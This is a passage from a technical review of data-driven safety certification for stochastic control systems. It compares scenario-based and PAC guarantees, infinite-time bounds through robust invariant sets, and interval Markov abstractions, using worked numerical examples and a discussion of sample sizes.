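However, the data-based version guarantees only one step. For any single state chosen in advance, the estimated average is reliable for 99.9 per cent of datasets, but the datasets that give unreliable estimates may differ from state to state. A run visits many states, so the guarantee would have to hold at all of them for the same dataset. The scenario approach avoids this problem because its definition of a bad disturbance covers every state.

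Averages also require far more data. The sample size grows with 1/τ² and with the square of the limit on the polynomial's coefficients. For the first test system, where that limit was 8 and τ was 0.01, the formula requires at least 21 million samples if the polynomial has a constant term. But the optimization took about a second, because it uses the samples in a single average instead of millions of separate constraints.

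Wu and colleagues tested both approaches on ten polynomial systems with two to six state variables. The approach that uses every sample certified no states in three of them, including the jet engine. It certified 97 per cent of the safe set in the six-variable system in under two minutes, using ε = 0.1. But with that ε, the guaranteed safety probability falls to 0.35 after ten steps, which is only 0.1 units of time in that model.

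None of the ten systems has a neural controller. The theorem would allow one, since a ReLU network is continuous, but the solver requires polynomial dynamics. With a neural controller, a different tool would have to prove the inequality over the whole safe set for each recorded disturbance.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, by Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), drops the requirement that f be known. Each data point is now a randomly chosen state paired with the state observed one step later. The method would suit a neural controller of any size, because it never examines the network.

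The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, a system starting there stays safe for one step with probability at least 1 − α₂. Exceptional states are unavoidable without a limit on how fast f can change, because the sample may miss a small region where the system behaves differently.

Wu and colleagues suggest applying the one-step guarantee repeatedly while the system runs. But α₁ measures the volume of the exceptional states, not how often the system visits them. A controller that steers towards a small target region may spend most of its time in the 1 per cent of states that a 99 per cent guarantee leaves out.

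### Guarantees with no time limit

The bound (1 − ε)ᵏ falls towards zero as the horizon grows. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) avoid this in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* by looking for a robust invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave under any disturbance. They then need samples only to bound the probability of reaching that set.

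Suppose the noise comes from a known bounded set, and every neighbourhood in that set has positive probability. Then the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever, from at least one state, exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set. If there is no robust invariant set, then for each safe state some finite sequence of disturbances drives the system out of the safe set. Sequences close to that one have positive probability. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps n and a probability q > 0 such that, from any safe state, the system leaves within n steps with probability at least q. The probability of staying safe for j periods of n steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows.

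The method first computes a robust invariant set S from f and the limits on the noise, without using samples. It then looks for a function h that is at most 0 on the unsafe states within reach and satisfies h(f(x, dⱼ)) ≥ γh(x) for every recorded disturbance and every safe state outside S. This time γ is greater than 1, so h must grow at every step until the system reaches S. If h is at most H outside S and starts at β or more, the system reaches S within

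K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps, provided that none of the disturbances on the way is bad. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For example, if H is twice β and γ is 1.2, then K = 4, and ε = 0.03 gives a bound of 0.885 for all time.

One of the test systems can be checked by hand. Its state (x, y) moves along a line through the origin, and each step multiplies its distance r from the origin by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where d lies between −1 and 1. This factor is largest when d = 1, where it equals 0.9 + r², so the largest robust invariant set is the disc with r² ≤ 0.1. That disc covers 10 per cent of the area of the safe disc, which has radius 1.

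But d has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so values near 1 almost never occur. With samples and ε = 0.03, the method certified 87 per cent of the safe disc in about three minutes. The bound is 0.97 for states that need one step to reach S and 0.63 for those that need 15. From the point (0.45, 0), the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.94, while the earlier finite-time method gives a lower bound of less than 0.05 on the probability of staying safe for 100 steps.

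In all nine systems, the region with a guaranteed safety probability of at least 0.8 for all time was larger than the regions that worst-case methods could certify. In a six-variable system, it covered 19 per cent of the safe set, compared with 6.5 per cent for the robust invariant set. The implementation avoids the earlier problem with multipliers by fitting their shape to a separate dataset and accounting for the one remaining coefficient in the sample size.

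The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed limits on the noise, which no finite sample can confirm. If gusts beyond these limits occur with probability one in a million at each step, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one such gust over a million steps, and that gust may push the system out of S. Gaussian noise has no limits, so this method can't certify the LiDAR robot.

### Interval abstractions from data

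Samples can also supply the transition bounds for a graph. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* lists statistical confidence limits, Lipschitz constants and other known properties of the system as sources for these bounds. It cites Badings and colleagues for systems with known linear dynamics and unknown noise, and Nazeri and colleagues for unknown dynamics with a known Lipschitz constant.

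If the dynamics are known and the noise is additive, the same recorded noise values can be used for every cell. In the one-dimensional example, the mean next states from M range from −0.5 to 0.5. A noise value of 0.1 shifts this range to [−0.4, 0.6], so every state in M stays in M. A value of 0.7 shifts it to [0.2, 1.2], so some states stay in M and others move to R. The share of noise values that take at least one state in a cell to a target estimates an upper bound on the transition probability, and the share that take every state there estimates a lower bound.

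For the move from M to R, the upper share tends to 0.1587 as the sample grows, close to the exact bound of 0.1573. For staying in M, the lower share tends to 0.683, well below the exact 0.840, because the count allows a different state for each noise value. With a neural controller, only the calculation of the range of mean next states changes, and the program can use linear bounds on the network for it.

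The program must then widen each share into an interval to allow for sampling error, and all the intervals must be correct at the same time. With 100 cells, there are 10,000 transitions, each with a lower and an upper limit, which makes 20,000 limits. If each limit had 95 per cent confidence, about 1,000 of them could be expected to be wrong. The union bound adds up the error probabilities, so if each limit is wrong with probability at most 0.05/20,000, or 2.5 in a million, all of them are correct with probability at least 95 per cent. This holds even if the errors are strongly related, as they are when all the cells share one set of noise values.

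The cost is moderate because the error probability again appears inside a logarithm. For a transition that never occurs in 10,000 samples, the upper limit is

ln(1/0.05)/10,000 = 0.0003 for a single limit

ln(20,000/0.05)/10,000 = 0.0013 for 20,000 limits

Sharing the confidence therefore raises the limit by a factor of 4.3, and bringing it back to 0.0003 takes 43,000 samples. With a million cells instead of 100, the factor would be about 10.5. A longer horizon does not increase the factor, since the same intervals apply at every step.

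The choice of formula can matter more than the number of transitions. These limits use the exact probability of seeing no events. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but gives the same margin for rare and common events, so its limit for an unseen transition would be 0.025, almost 20 times higher.

The limit of 0.0013 per step adds up across the graph, as does the smallest value that the LiDAR robot's binary search can return. If there are ten unsafe cells and no sample reaches them, the limit on the failure probability over six steps is still 7.5 per cent. Merging all unsafe states into a single node reduces this to 0.8 per cent. Lowering that node's limit to one in a million per step would take almost 13 million samples, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real machine.

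The error allowance, which is the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong, must also be divided among all other uses of the same data. An engineer who tries five polynomial degrees, each at 99.9 per cent confidence, and keeps the best certificate can claim only 99.5 per cent confidence, because the five error probabilities can add up to 0.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues criticize an earlier data-driven method for using its full error allowance at several stages of the calculation instead of dividing it among them.

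Rare transitions cause another difficulty when the requirement has no time limit, such as visiting a charging station again and again. If a transition has been seen only a few times, the lower bound on its probability may be zero, which lets the imagined adversary remove it from the graph. *Automata-Theoretic Verification* proves that standard methods for ordinary Markov decision processes extend to interval models if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. Otherwise, the program has to solve a game against the adversary, using more restrictive automata to represent the requirement.
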